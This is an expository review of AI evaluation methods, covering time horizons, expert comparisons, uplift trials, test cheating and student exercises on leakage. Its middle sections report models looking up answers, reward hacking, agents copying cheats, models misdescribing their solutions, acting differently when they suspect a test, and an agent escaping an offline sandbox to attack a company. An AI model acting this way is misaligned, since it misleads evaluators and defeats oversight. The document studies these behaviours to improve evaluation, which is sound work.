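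In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) question whether human time is an even scale of difficulty. They estimated the difficulty of METR's 228 tasks directly from the results of 26 models. Difficulty rose steadily with the logarithm of human time, except that tasks taking people between about two and 30 minutes were all about equally hard. A model whose horizon goes from three minutes to 30 has therefore improved much less than one that goes from 30 minutes to five hours, although the chart shows both as a tenfold gain. They also note that for 29% of the tasks, the human time is an expert's estimate because METR could not get enough valid attempts.

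The AI Futures Project, which writes scenarios of rapid AI progress, has called METR's test "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs" (quoted in Transformer's *Against the METR graph*). Going from a horizon of one working week to one working year takes 5.6 doublings, or about 20 months at the latest rate and three years at the 196-day rate. Both estimates assume that task difficulty will keep rising with the time people need as it has so far, and Nguyen and Fithian see no reason why it must. Another range of task lengths over which difficulty barely rises would let horizons shoot up with little real improvement, while a range over which it rises steeply would stall them.

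Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares extrapolated horizons with data from inside two AI companies. At 80% success, the extrapolations are 33 times as long as OpenAI's measure of its own internal work and 41 times as long as Google's. Much of that gap could reflect the difference between tidy tasks and messy ones, which METR acknowledges. Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations implied, which is more damaging to the forecasts. This is evidence about real work, which the benchmark only approximates, though four months at one company can't overturn a trend of several years.

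### Comparing finished work

Many jobs produce work that no automatic test can grade, such as a legal brief or a care plan. For OpenAI's benchmark GDPval, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) asked professionals in 44 occupations, with 14 years' experience on average, to supply tasks from their own work and their finished results. Other experts in the same occupation then compared a model's result with the professional's, without knowing which was which. The best model at launch, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6% of the comparisons. OpenAI later reported 70.9% for GPT-5.2.

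Blind comparison makes experts less likely to mark a model down for being a machine, though they may still guess from its style. It also requires no answer key. But a model that wins 30% of comparisons, ties 20% and loses 50% has a combined rate of 50% wins and ties, and it is not at parity because it loses more often than it wins. The rate also counts a slightly clumsy report and a dangerous care plan as equal losses. And because each task comes with full instructions, the test leaves out the work of finding out what a client wants.

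A model's win rate can rise without its work becoming good enough to use. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI and judged the results by the standard Epoch expects of its employees. None of them met that standard, including the two that lead Epoch's index of general capability. One employer's tasks are a narrow sample, but an employer would want to know whether a model's work meets this standard. Developers can also choose to stop reporting a comparison. EconoTimes (2026) points out that OpenAI published no GDPval result for GPT-6 Astra.

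### People working with AI

Most people who use a model at work don't hand over the whole job, so the useful comparison is often between a person with the model and the same kind of person without it. Researchers call the difference uplift, and they measure it by randomly assigning people or tasks to each condition. A model's score when working alone predicts uplift poorly. Models did well on coding benchmarks in 2025, but in METR's trial that year, experienced open-source developers took 19% longer on tasks where they could use AI than on tasks where they couldn't. Afterwards, they still believed that AI had sped them up.

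Models have improved a great deal since then, and it is becoming hard to arrange a condition without AI. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) instead compares people using different models. METR randomly assigned participants either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5, and gave them eight hours of active work to make a model-training script run faster. Those with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the level the others reached in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up.

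This was a pilot with a single, easily measured task, so the figure may not hold for research in general. It also measures the advantage of one model over another, not how much either helps compared with working alone. The design's great strength is that people and model work together, so it still gives a meaningful answer when the model is better at the task than any of the participants.

### Beyond the best available expert

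Once a model beats every expert that an evaluator can find, the human baseline shows only that the model outperformed those experts on that test. A chemist's score can't show whether a model at 95% is slightly or vastly more capable than one at 90%. In safety testing, evaluators can no longer cite below-expert performance as evidence that such a model is harmless, but its score doesn't show how much harm it could do.

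Time horizons have a similar limit. If nobody has finished a task, its human time is a guess, and paying several professionals to spend a month each on the same problem is expensive. Nguyen and Fithian doubt that METR's original method can go much beyond its longest tasks, which take about 30 hours. As a partial substitute, they suggest plotting each model's estimated ability, the α in the logistic equation, without converting it into human time. After rescaling, their ability estimates almost coincided with METR's published horizons. Evaluators could keep tracking progress by comparing models with one another, but they would lose the units that made the chart easy to understand.

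Experts remain useful for checking a machine's work after they can no longer match it. A mathematician who could not have found a proof may still be able to follow it, and engineers can measure a program's speed even if none of them could have written it. Where success depends on judgement, people are often still ahead and can serve as an ordinary baseline. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models in METR's November tests were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR also had the models design new evaluations of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful.

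## Systems that recognise or interfere with the test

Highleyman's character readers could not distinguish a test card from any other card or change the answer key. Nobody wrote these conditions down as assumptions, because no machine of the time could violate them. An agent can violate both. It can search the web for its test questions, change files on the computer that will grade it, and write in its reasoning that the situation looks like a test.

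An agent may inflate its score by looking up an answer that its testers wanted it to work out. This differs from contamination, in which the answer got into the model during training. An agent may also inflate its score by satisfying the grader without doing the task, for example by writing code that handles only the inputs the tests check. Researchers call this reward hacking, a term from reinforcement learning, where models trained with rewards sometimes learn to collect them in ways nobody intended.

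An agent may also behave differently because it suspects it is being tested, which can distort the result in either direction. It might follow rules more carefully than it would in ordinary use, or take a risk that it would avoid with a customer's real files. A model's recognition that it is being tested is called evaluation awareness.

### Looking up the answer

BrowseComp is a set of 1,266 questions whose answers are short but hard to find on the web. In March 2026 Anthropic reported that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had reached some of the answers in unintended ways. Anthropic then corrected the model's system card, the report that a developer publishes on a model's abilities and risks. An improved check had flagged 11 answers from a set-up in which several agents worked together. Anthropic blocked the leaked material and reran those questions, and the agents still got eight right. The score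 fell from 86.81% to 86.57%. If Anthropic had marked all 11 wrong, the score would have fallen to about 85.9%.

The effect was much larger on Cybench, where an agent has to break into a practice system and find a hidden string of characters. The challenges come from past competitions, and people have posted solutions online. Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, gave 22 models a web search tool and 23 of these challenges. Of the 506 attempts, 210 passed (41.5%), but only 132 (26.1%) passed without any sign of cheating.

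The other 78 passes may not all count as cheating, because the agents had a search tool and no instruction against using it to find solutions. Still, a pass obtained that way is poor evidence that the model can break into a system. Kouremetis and colleagues also repeated the experiment with two sets of instructions. When they told the agents to solve the challenge legitimately and not to search for the solution, 30 of 204 passes (14.7%) still involved cheating. When they added that they were monitoring the agents and would fail any that cheated, 11 of 185 passes (5.9%) did.

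The instructions also changed how many challenges the models solved honestly. These are the results for five of the models, out of 23 challenges:

| Model | Passes, no rule | Clean passes, no rule | Clean passes, told not to cheat | Clean passes, warned of failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 19 | 8 | 20 | 14 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 20 | 15 | 12 | 17 |
| GPT-5.5 | 19 | 15 | 17 | 16 |
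| GPT-5.4 | 10 | 2 | 9 | 7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 9 | 3 | 10 | 10 |

Kouremetis and colleagues ran each combination once and estimate that chance can shift a model's total by about four challenges, far less than Opus 4.8's rise from 8 to 20. They describe its original score as inflated 2.4 times, since it passed 19 challenges and solved eight cleanly. This is misleading as a statement about ability, because the model could solve about 20 when told to do so honestly. A model that looks up an answer may also have been able to work it out, so the number of clean passes is closer to a lower bound on ability than to an estimate of it. Across all the models with valid runs, the clean rate rose from 26.1% to 36.0% under the milder instruction. The audit may have missed some cheating, but the original pass rate of 41.5% probably overstated ability by much less than the 15-point gap between it and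 the original clean rate.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, looked for cheating in its own hacking tests. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* defines cheating as taking a shortcut to the goal through an out-of-scope or forbidden action. All five models tested attempted it. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, gives the rates over 475 runs of each model: 14.1% for GPT-5.4, 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 11.4% for GPT-5.5, 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview. AISI treats these as lower bounds because its automated monitor may have missed some attempts.

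AISI's figures are rates of attempted cheating, so they don't mean that about a tenth of its published successes are false. The comparable figures from Kouremetis and colleagues are 33.0% of attempts with no rule, 18.6% with the milder instruction and 8.5% with the warning. AISI's tasks had explicit rules, which may be why its rates are near the lower end of that range. Neither study found a relationship between a model's capability and how often it cheated.

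### Satisfying the grader

METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) described models that got impossibly high scores by exploiting faults in the scoring code or the task set-up. When METR asked about such strategies, the models disavowed them, so misunderstanding what users want doesn't explain the behaviour.

*BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) planted shortcuts in the data rather than in the grader. It gave seven agents a training set and a public test set and asked them to build prediction models. In one task, records from the same source, such as one user, appeared in both sets. This familiar form of leakage let an agent score well by looking up each user's typical value. The agents' final solutions exploited the overlap in 82.5% of runs on that task. Across all three tasks, they used a planted shortcut in 57.1% of runs.

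The agents had instructions to optimise the public score. In half the runs the instructions also warned against leakage and similar shortcuts, but the rate fell only from 60.2% to 54.0%, which weakens the objection that the agents were just doing as they were told. Instructions had worked far better on Cybench, so evaluators have to test their effect on each new benchmark.

An ordinary held-out test set exposed the shortcuts. Prasad and colleagues kept back data that the agents never saw and that contained no overlap. In the two tasks with a real pattern to learn, every solution they classed as reward hacking did worse on the hidden data than on the public data, usually by a wide margin.

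Agents can also learn to cheat from one another. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. When the instructions said that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% of agents cheated before seeing any teammate's work, compared with 94% of those that saw a teammate's accepted cheat. In networks of 256 agents, the rate was 44% for agents with a cheating neighbour and 2% for the others. A test that lets agents share a record of their work therefore produces far fewer independent results than it has agents.

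### Whether the newest models cheat less

The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, published by the testing company Gray Swan in December 2026, compares how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Averaged over 25 scenarios, the share of runs with cheating was 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 1.1% for GPT-6.2 Sol, but 8.0% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 18.6% for Gemini 4 Hydrogen. All four are among the newest models in the tracker, so its figures don't show that new models in general have stopped cheating.

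Faisal (2026) gives more of the results in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 both cheated in 4.1% of runs, xAI's Grok 4.7 in 50.9% and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. Most of these differences are between developers. The clearest sign of change over time is at Anthropic, whose earlier Opus 5 cheated in 14.1% of runs. The interval for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, so an improvement is likely, though its size is uncertain.

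A model's cheating rate also depends heavily on the test. The forum post *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports preliminary results from another benchmark of tempting shortcuts. Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs and Opus 5.5 in about 30%, although Gray Swan reports the same rate for both. Fable 5.2's rate was near zero in almost every environment, and it cheated often in only two. In some of those runs, it also described its solution inaccurately, which at first made the grader's finding look like a false alarm.

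### How researchers measure evaluation awareness

A low rate of cheating is less reassuring if the model behaved well only because it recognised the test. The simplest way to check is to search transcripts for remarks about being tested. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) did this for simulated jobs in which a model helps with research at an AI company and has chances to sabotage it. With written reasoning turned on, Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned the possibility of a test in 36.3% of cases, and an early version of Opus 4.5 did so in 17.1%. This method misses any suspicion the model doesn't write down.

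Researchers can also ask models directly to identify tests. Souly and colleagues showed models two transcripts and asked which was more likely to come from a test, so guessing would be right half the time. They also asked models at the end of a transcript whether it had been a test. These questions measure whether a model can recognise a test when prompted, which it may never try to do otherwise.

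Researchers with access to a model's internal activity can look for signs that it recognises a test without saying so. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic used interpretability tools, which read this activity, on transcripts of its behavioural tests. A judge model then scored each transcript from 1 to 10, where 6 or more meant that awareness of a test had shaped a specific choice. Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more in 43% of transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models.

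A model may suspect a test because the environment looks artificial, with an unconvincing user or implausibly convenient files, or because the task is unusual. To separate these causes, Souly and colleagues collected records of AISI staff using the coding tool Claude Code for real work, then had models do the same tasks in a simulator. The best model told the simulated transcripts from the real ones only 62% of the time, and most did worse than chance, so the simulator was fairly convincing. But when the simulated task offered an opportunity for sabotage, models judged the transcript more test-like than real use, and this difference must have come mainly from the task.

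Better simulation can reduce suspicion caused by the environment. Sonnet 4.5 judged transcripts from Souly and colleagues' simulator less test-like than those from the standard version of the same tool 74% of the time. Suspicion caused by the task is harder to remove, since many risks worth testing arise only in situations models rarely meet. It may also matter less, because a model given the same strange task by a real user would probably suspect a test then too, so its behaviour in the simulation would still be a reasonable guide. Suspicion caused by a fake-looking environment would not arise in real use, which makes behaviour in the simulation a less reliable guide.

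### How much awareness distorts results

Under Anthropic's published principles, Claude may notice that it is being tested but should behave the same way regardless. On this view, test awareness is harmless if it doesn't change behaviour. cheema accepts this goal but objects that Anthropic reports how common awareness is without estimating how much it changes Mythos 5.2's behaviour, or in which direction.

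Some arithmetic shows why the missing estimate matters. Suppose a model cheats at rate u when it doesn't suspect a test and at rate a when it does, and that it recognises a share q of tests. The measured rate is qa + (1 − q)u, which is lower than u by q(u − a). If the two rates are equal, the measured rate is accurate even if the model recognises every test.

peralice estimated the difference for two models by adding a sentence to the instructions saying that the environment was part of a benchmark. Fable 5.1's cheating hardly changed, from 57% to 53%. Fable 5.2's fell from 34% to 7%. If each model recognised half its tests, the measured rate would be too low by 2 points for Fable 5.1 and by 13.5 for Fable 5.2.

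That is a large distortion, but the evidence comes from a few days' work on one environment, chosen because the models cheated there. Telling a model that it is in a benchmark may also have a different effect from letting it come to suspect this itself, because the model could take the statement as a hint to behave. The experiment does show that evaluators can't assume the effect is small because it was small for the previous model. The OpenAI system card for GPT-6 Astra also lists awareness of being tested among the limitations of the company's alignment tests.

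### What the countermeasures cost

AISI manually reviews transcripts for every capability result it publishes, and says that to the best of its knowledge no undetected cheating has inflated those results. Manual review can't rule out such cheating, because reviewers may miss it. It is also slow, and Kouremetis and colleagues had about 168,000 messages to check. Their judge model missed signs of cheating in transcripts of over 100 messages, so they added an automatic search for suspicious patterns and a human reviewer. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, built a similar tool to search its old transcripts.

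Evaluators can't rely on asking a model whether it cheated. The models in AISI's study described their cheating as wrong less than half the time, and often didn't mention it in their written reasoning. Cheating can make a result unusable, and AISI reports that it significantly affected METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol.

Reporting passes and legitimate solutions separately takes little extra work once somebody has read the transcripts, and it keeps readers from mistaking a looked-up answer for skill. But evaluators have to agree on what counts as cheating, and the Cybench results show that the count of legitimate solutions can understate ability. Anthropic's approach on BrowseComp was better. It removed the leak and reran the affected questions, which tested whether the model could answer them without it.

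**Isolating the environment.** An agent without internet access can't look up solutions online. But BrowseComp needs internet access, and other tests become less realistic without it. In one exercise, AISI deliberately left internet access on because a capable human attacker would have it. A sealed environment may also look more artificial and so increase an agent's awareness that it is being tested. Isolation can also fail. Faisal reports that in July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity benchmark escaped an offline environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. In a less serious case at AISI, a faulty set-up had made a task impossible, and the model tried to get into AISI's evaluation systems from outside. It set off a security alert but did no damage.

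Evaluators can build tests from records of actual work and check whether a system behaves the same way in the tests as in real use. OpenAI simulated more than 54,000 tasks from its staff's use of Codex, its coding agent. GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. Such tasks are less likely to look like tests, but records of real use are private, and developers have far more of them than outsiders do. Routine work also gives a system few chances to misbehave in the rare, serious ways that worry safety evaluators most.

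### Blind trials and emissions tests

Other fields have long dealt with subjects that react to being tested. Patients in a blind drug trial know they are in a trial but not whether they are taking the drug or a placebo, so their expectations affect both groups alike. Some studies of doctors also conceal when the test is happening, by sending actors who pose as patients. The doctors agree to these visits in advance but don't know when to expect them, and researchers ask afterwards whether they recognised the actor. Asking a model whether a transcript came from a test serves the same purpose.

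Other fields also guard against tampering. Sports authorities seal an athlete's sample in two bottles and keep the second to check a positive result, much as Prasad and colleagues kept a second test set that their agents could not access.

An earlier example is the software in some Volkswagen diesel cars, which detected the conditions of a laboratory emissions test and ran the pollution controls fully only then. Researchers at West Virginia University helped to expose this by measuring exhaust on the road, where one car emitted 15 to 35 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Volkswagen's engineers wrote the software on purpose, whereas a language model can learn to treat tests differently without anyone intending it, but the remedy in both cases is to compare the test with real use.

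Hiding a test from its subject is new to machine learning but has long been done in fields such as medicine and car inspection. Evaluators can give a model that keeps no memory between runs the same test a hundred times, with and without a sentence revealing that it is a test. This is harder with doctors, because a doctor who has spotted one actor posing as a patient will watch for the next. However, nobody can yet make a simulated high-stakes job look identical to a real one, the way a manufacturer can make a placebo look identical to the drug. Published descriptions of how evaluators disguise their tests may also end up in the next model's training data, which could help it recognise them.

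## Teaching evaluation so that it lasts

Students can learn evaluation from textbooks, university courses and guides by AI companies, but these sources cover very different material. A student who relies on only one will miss much of what they need to evaluate language models or agents.

### What current books and courses cover

The 2025 textbook *Machine Learning Evaluation*, by Japkowicz and Boukouvalas, concentrates on classifiers. It covers metrics, data splitting and statistical tests in detail, then turns to other kinds of learning, deployment and responsible use. Text generation takes up about five of its 400 pages. Hardt's book on benchmarks, published in print in October 2026, also begins with held-out data, but it has whole chapters on test-set reuse, labelling, language models and rankings that combine many tasks.

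Two shorter sources put more weight on recent systems. Freire, in *Metrics, Validation and Overfitting*, a lecture for an introductory course at Emory University, gets from basic metrics to language models in one session. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* is a guide for engineers who are building agents. In this table, a topic counts as covered if it has its own heading in a book, or explicit advice in the lecture or guide:

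| Topic | Japkowicz and Boukouvalas | Hardt | Freire | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How to score answers | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Training and test sets | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Error bars or statistical tests | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Model judges | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Fairness between groups | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Repeated agent runs in a clean environment | No | No | No | Yes |
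| Human baselines | No | No | No | No |

Scoring is the only topic all four sources cover. Freire's lecture gives contamination one line, and neither book has a heading for it. Anthropic advises checking that experts could pass each task, which is less than measuring a human baseline.

The gaps have practical consequences. Anthropic sensibly advises teams to start with 20 to 50 tasks, because early changes to an agent tend to have large effects, and to use more tasks later to detect smaller ones. But its guide doesn't explain how to calculate how many. Japkowicz and Boukouvalas's readers could do that calculation, but they might not think to delete the files left over from one agent run before starting the next.

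None of the four is built around measurement theory, the study of how to infer a hidden ability from test answers. *AI Measurement Science*, an online textbook from Stanford by Truong and Koyejo, is mainly about measurement theory and begins with validity. Zrnic (2026) combines the two traditions in a Stanford statistics course, with lectures on held-out data, adaptivity, validity and distribution shift, though the schedule lists none on agents.

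### Whether the teaching works

There is little evidence about which ways of teaching evaluation work, and most of it comes from studies of students' mistakes. *Identifying Common Errors in Open-Ended Machine Learning Projects* (Skripchuk, Shi and Price, 2022) examined over 2,500 code cells from 19 team projects in an advanced course and found that misuse of test data was among the most common errors. A follow-up study, *Common Errors in Machine Learning Projects* (Zimmermann, Allin and Zhang, 2023), examined 30 project reports from an undergraduate course.

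*Effective Strategies For Teaching Machine Learning* (Moosvi, Fund and colleagues, 2026) reports that 93% of projects in the second study had an evaluation-data error. This broad category includes inconsistent splits and overlooked differences between the training and test data, so the figure doesn't mean that 93% of the projects reported inflated scores. The courses didn't eliminate these errors. They may have made them less common, but neither study had a comparison group to test that.

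Moosvi and colleagues, six instructors who pooled the methods they use, report that students know they should set the test set aside but struggle with what counts as "using" it. Some students rescale their data with an average that includes the test cases. *Machine Learning Students Overfit to Overfitting* (2022) found confusion about the related idea of overfitting. The misconceptions it collects from homework and examinations include the belief that a model can't overfit with 10,000 data points.

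One of the six instructors has students reproduce published results that depended on leakage, and then evaluate the same models correctly. In another case, students find that a published model's errors are about as large as those from always predicting the average. Moosvi and colleagues say students become more sceptical of results that look too good, but describe their evidence as anecdotal.

People also learn on the job. *Data Leakage in Automotive Perception* (2026), an interview study of engineers who work on vision systems for cars, found that machine learning specialists could explain how leakage happens, while other staff had a vaguer idea of it. One system designer said the job didn't require thinking about leakage. What people know about leakage therefore seems to depend on their daily tasks, which is a problem if the person who assembles the test data isn't a specialist.

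Checklists are another way to teach good practice. *REFORMS* (2023), a reporting standard for science that uses machine learning, has a section on leakage that begins with separating training and test data. *Navigating Pitfalls* (2025) gives coding mistakes short names, such as "Impute early" for filling in missing values before splitting the data. Students could search their own code for each mistake.

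Publishing a checklist doesn't ensure that people use it. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) compiled about 102,000 reported results for 5,816 models. For 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric, the record lacked at least one basic setting needed to reproduce the result. Reuel and colleagues argue that forms are a burden and that few developers have adopted them, so the cards draw most of their information from existing databases.

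These figures describe reporting and don't measure whether students learn from filling in a card. Filling one in could still be a good class exercise. Students would take one published score and look for information under the framework's five headings: design, preparation, execution, later maintenance and reporting. They would then explain how each gap limits what a reader can conclude from the score.

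### Assumptions before tools

Truong and Koyejo explain each method's assumptions, when it applies and how it can fail. The argument for teaching this way is that students who understand why a method works can recognize the cases where it will fail.

Moosvi and colleagues ask students to compare ways of standardising a measurement, which means subtracting an average and dividing by a standard deviation. The code can calculate these two numbers from the whole dataset, from the training and test sets separately, or from the training set alone. A student who remembers only "split the data first" might accept the separate calculations because they never mix the two sets.

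The test assumes that the program treats each test case as it would treat a new case in real use. If blood pressure in the training set averages 120 with a standard deviation of 10, a new patient with a reading of 140 gets a standardised value of 2. A clinic that sees one patient at a time has no separate average for new patients, so only the third method matches real use.

The same assumption applies to agents. In some of Anthropic's internal tests, Claude gained an unfair advantage by reading the project's change history, which recorded earlier attempts at the task. A customer's project would not contain those attempts. A student who asks whether the agent would have this information in real use could find the fault without having heard of it.

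The opposing argument is that abstract principles transfer poorly and that students need tools they can use in their first job. The project studies support the claim about transfer. Courses typically teach students to reserve the test set for the final evaluation, yet many students still misuse it. Zimmermann and colleagues attribute some errors to students' difficulty connecting concepts.

Tools can also catch mistakes that students don't recognise. *Data Leakage in Notebooks* (2022) describes a program that traces how data move through code and flags common forms of leakage. But such a program can't detect from the code alone that two rows describe the same patient, so somebody still has to know to check for this. Tools also go out of date. *Will today's evaluation methods still be relevant in 5-10 years* (2025) gives a practitioner's informed opinion that today's prompting tricks will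 become obsolete while error analysis will stay useful.

No study here compares the two orders of teaching. The students' mistakes are a good reason not to teach principles as slogans, but they don't show that students would do better with tools alone. A reasonable compromise is to teach each assumption through a current tool and then have students apply it to a different kind of system. This takes time, so a course would have to cover fewer tools. The three exercises below follow this approach.

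### Exercise 1: choosing the best of 1,000 random classifiers

This exercise shows how adaptivity can ruin a small test set. Students take 100 MNIST images and ask whether each digit is even. They write a function that turns an image's pixels and a seed number into an arbitrary but repeatable yes or no. Each seed gives a different classifier, and none can recognise digits.

The students score 1,000 of these classifiers on the 100 images and keep the best. They also build a second system from all the classifiers that got more than half the images right, about 460 of them, by taking a majority vote. Finally, they test both systems on 10,000 other images. They should get roughly these results:

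| System | Accuracy on the 100 images | Accuracy on 10,000 new images |
|---|---|---|
| Typical random classifier | 50% | 50% |
| Best of 1,000 | 66% | 50% |
| Majority vote | 97% | 50% |

Next, students replace the random classifiers with 50 small neural networks trained from different seeds. The best network's score should fall much less on new images, and students have to explain why the same selection rule inflated the score less.

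With a language model, students test 50 wordings of one prompt on 100 arithmetic problems. If every wording had a true accuracy of 70% and their errors were independent, the best would score about 80% by chance. In practice the wordings will share errors, so the gap should be smaller. Students then retest the winner and the original wording on 1,000 new problems. Some wordings may really be better, but only the part of the winner's lead over the original that remains in the retest counts as evidence of that.

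In the agent version, students run an agent once on each of 20 tasks under each of eight scaffold settings. If the settings make no difference and every attempt has an even chance of success, the best setting will solve about 13 tasks. Students then run that setting once on each of 40 new tasks, where it should solve about 20, give or take three. The exercise takes 200 agent runs, so a class may need to share the results.

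### Exercise 2: auditing twenty items

Students draw 20 items at random from a benchmark already used to score several systems. The random draw avoids the bias of inspecting only the items that systems got wrong. Two students independently check each item for faults, without seeing the systems' answers, and a third settles any disagreement. The class then repairs or drops the faulty items and scores every system again.

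Suppose the students find four faults. The answer key is wrong on two items, the grader rejects a correct answer to a third because of its format, and a fourth has two defensible answers. They correct the first three and drop the fourth:

| Scoring | System A | System B | System C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, 20 items | 14 | 13 | 12 |
| Sound items only, 16 items | 10 | 12 | 11 |
| After repairs, 19 items | 11 | 15 | 13 |

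System A falls from first to last. It had matched both wrong answers in the key, so students should check whether its training data included the test.

They should also check whether the new order could be due to chance. Suppose that on the 19 items, B alone is right on six and A alone is right on two. If the systems were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur about 29% of the time. The audit showed that the original ranking was unreliable, but 19 items are too few to establish a new one.

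With a classifier, QuickDraw is a good source of items because about two of every 20 sketches should have wrong labels. A class using MNIST would probably find none in a sample that size.

When students evaluate a language model, they also check whether the question has one clear answer and whether the grader accepts different ways of writing that answer. Anthropic considers a task good if two experts would independently agree on whether an answer passes.

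In the agent version of the exercise, students have to read the instructions, the grading code and some records of what agents did. By OpenAI's estimate, about six in a sample of 20 tasks from the original SWE-Bench Pro should be broken. Engineers needed roughly an hour to repair each task, so this version suits a team.

Two examples from Anthropic could prepare students for grading faults. Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, where the grader marked "96.12" wrong because the expected answer was "96.124991…". The score rose to 95% after Anthropic fixed several faults and switched to a less restrictive scaffold. Anthropic made these changes together, so students can't tell how much each contributed. In the second example, the instructions for some of METR's tasks were to reach a certain score, but the grader required a higher one. Models that followed the instructions scored lower than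 models that ignored them.

### Exercise 3: writing the claim that a score supports

The last exercise comes from Stanford University's *AI Measurement Science* (2026), a course that accompanies Truong and Koyejo's book. Students judge six real claims about benchmarks on five kinds of validity, predict their classmates' judgements, and test their arguments in structured debates.

A shorter version starts with a single score. Students write the strongest claim that it supports, then a broader claim that someone might be tempted to make, and then the evidence missing for the broader claim. A good answer names the system, the tasks and the conditions, and suggests a study that could supply each missing piece. For example:

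| System and result | Claim it supports | Broader claim | Missing evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier: 99.9% accuracy for a disease that affects 1 person in 1,000 | It is wrong about 1 person in 1,000 in this population | It can detect the disease | The share of sick people it identifies |
| Language model: top score on a general knowledge test | It did best on these questions | It is the best choice for questions on military doctrine | Scores on doctrine questions, and a trial with people who use doctrine |
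| Agent: 40 of 50 simulated refunds completed, one attempt each | It completes about 80% of such refunds in this scaffold | It can handle refunds unsupervised | Repeated runs, harder customers and a check on payments it shouldn't have made |

The classifier example comes from Freire's lecture. A program that calls everyone healthy would also be 99.9% accurate, but it would miss every sick person. Students would need roughly 100 sick people to estimate, to within about 10 percentage points, the share that a classifier finds. A random sample of the population would need about 100,000 people to include that many, so students might propose recruiting patients with a known diagnosis instead.

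Garrett Alarcon, a student on the Stanford course, tested a claim like the one in the second row. He wrote 3,827 questions based on US military publications and gave them to 11 language models. The models' ranking on his questions had a correlation of only 0.37 with their ranking on each of two general benchmarks. The two models that led on the general benchmarks came seventh and tenth on his test. But with only 11 models, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from slightly negative to strongly positive. The result is a good reason for a military buyer to run its own test, but it doesn't show that general benchmarks are useless to that buyer.

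If the 50 refunds are independent, the agent's 95% interval is 67% to 89%. Students should also ask whether the grader checked the payment records or relied on the agent's report.

Students will probably disagree about which missing evidence matters most, as Bean and colleagues' expert reviewers often disagreed about benchmark papers. An instructor could grade students' reasons and use the debate to find out which disagreements more data would settle.
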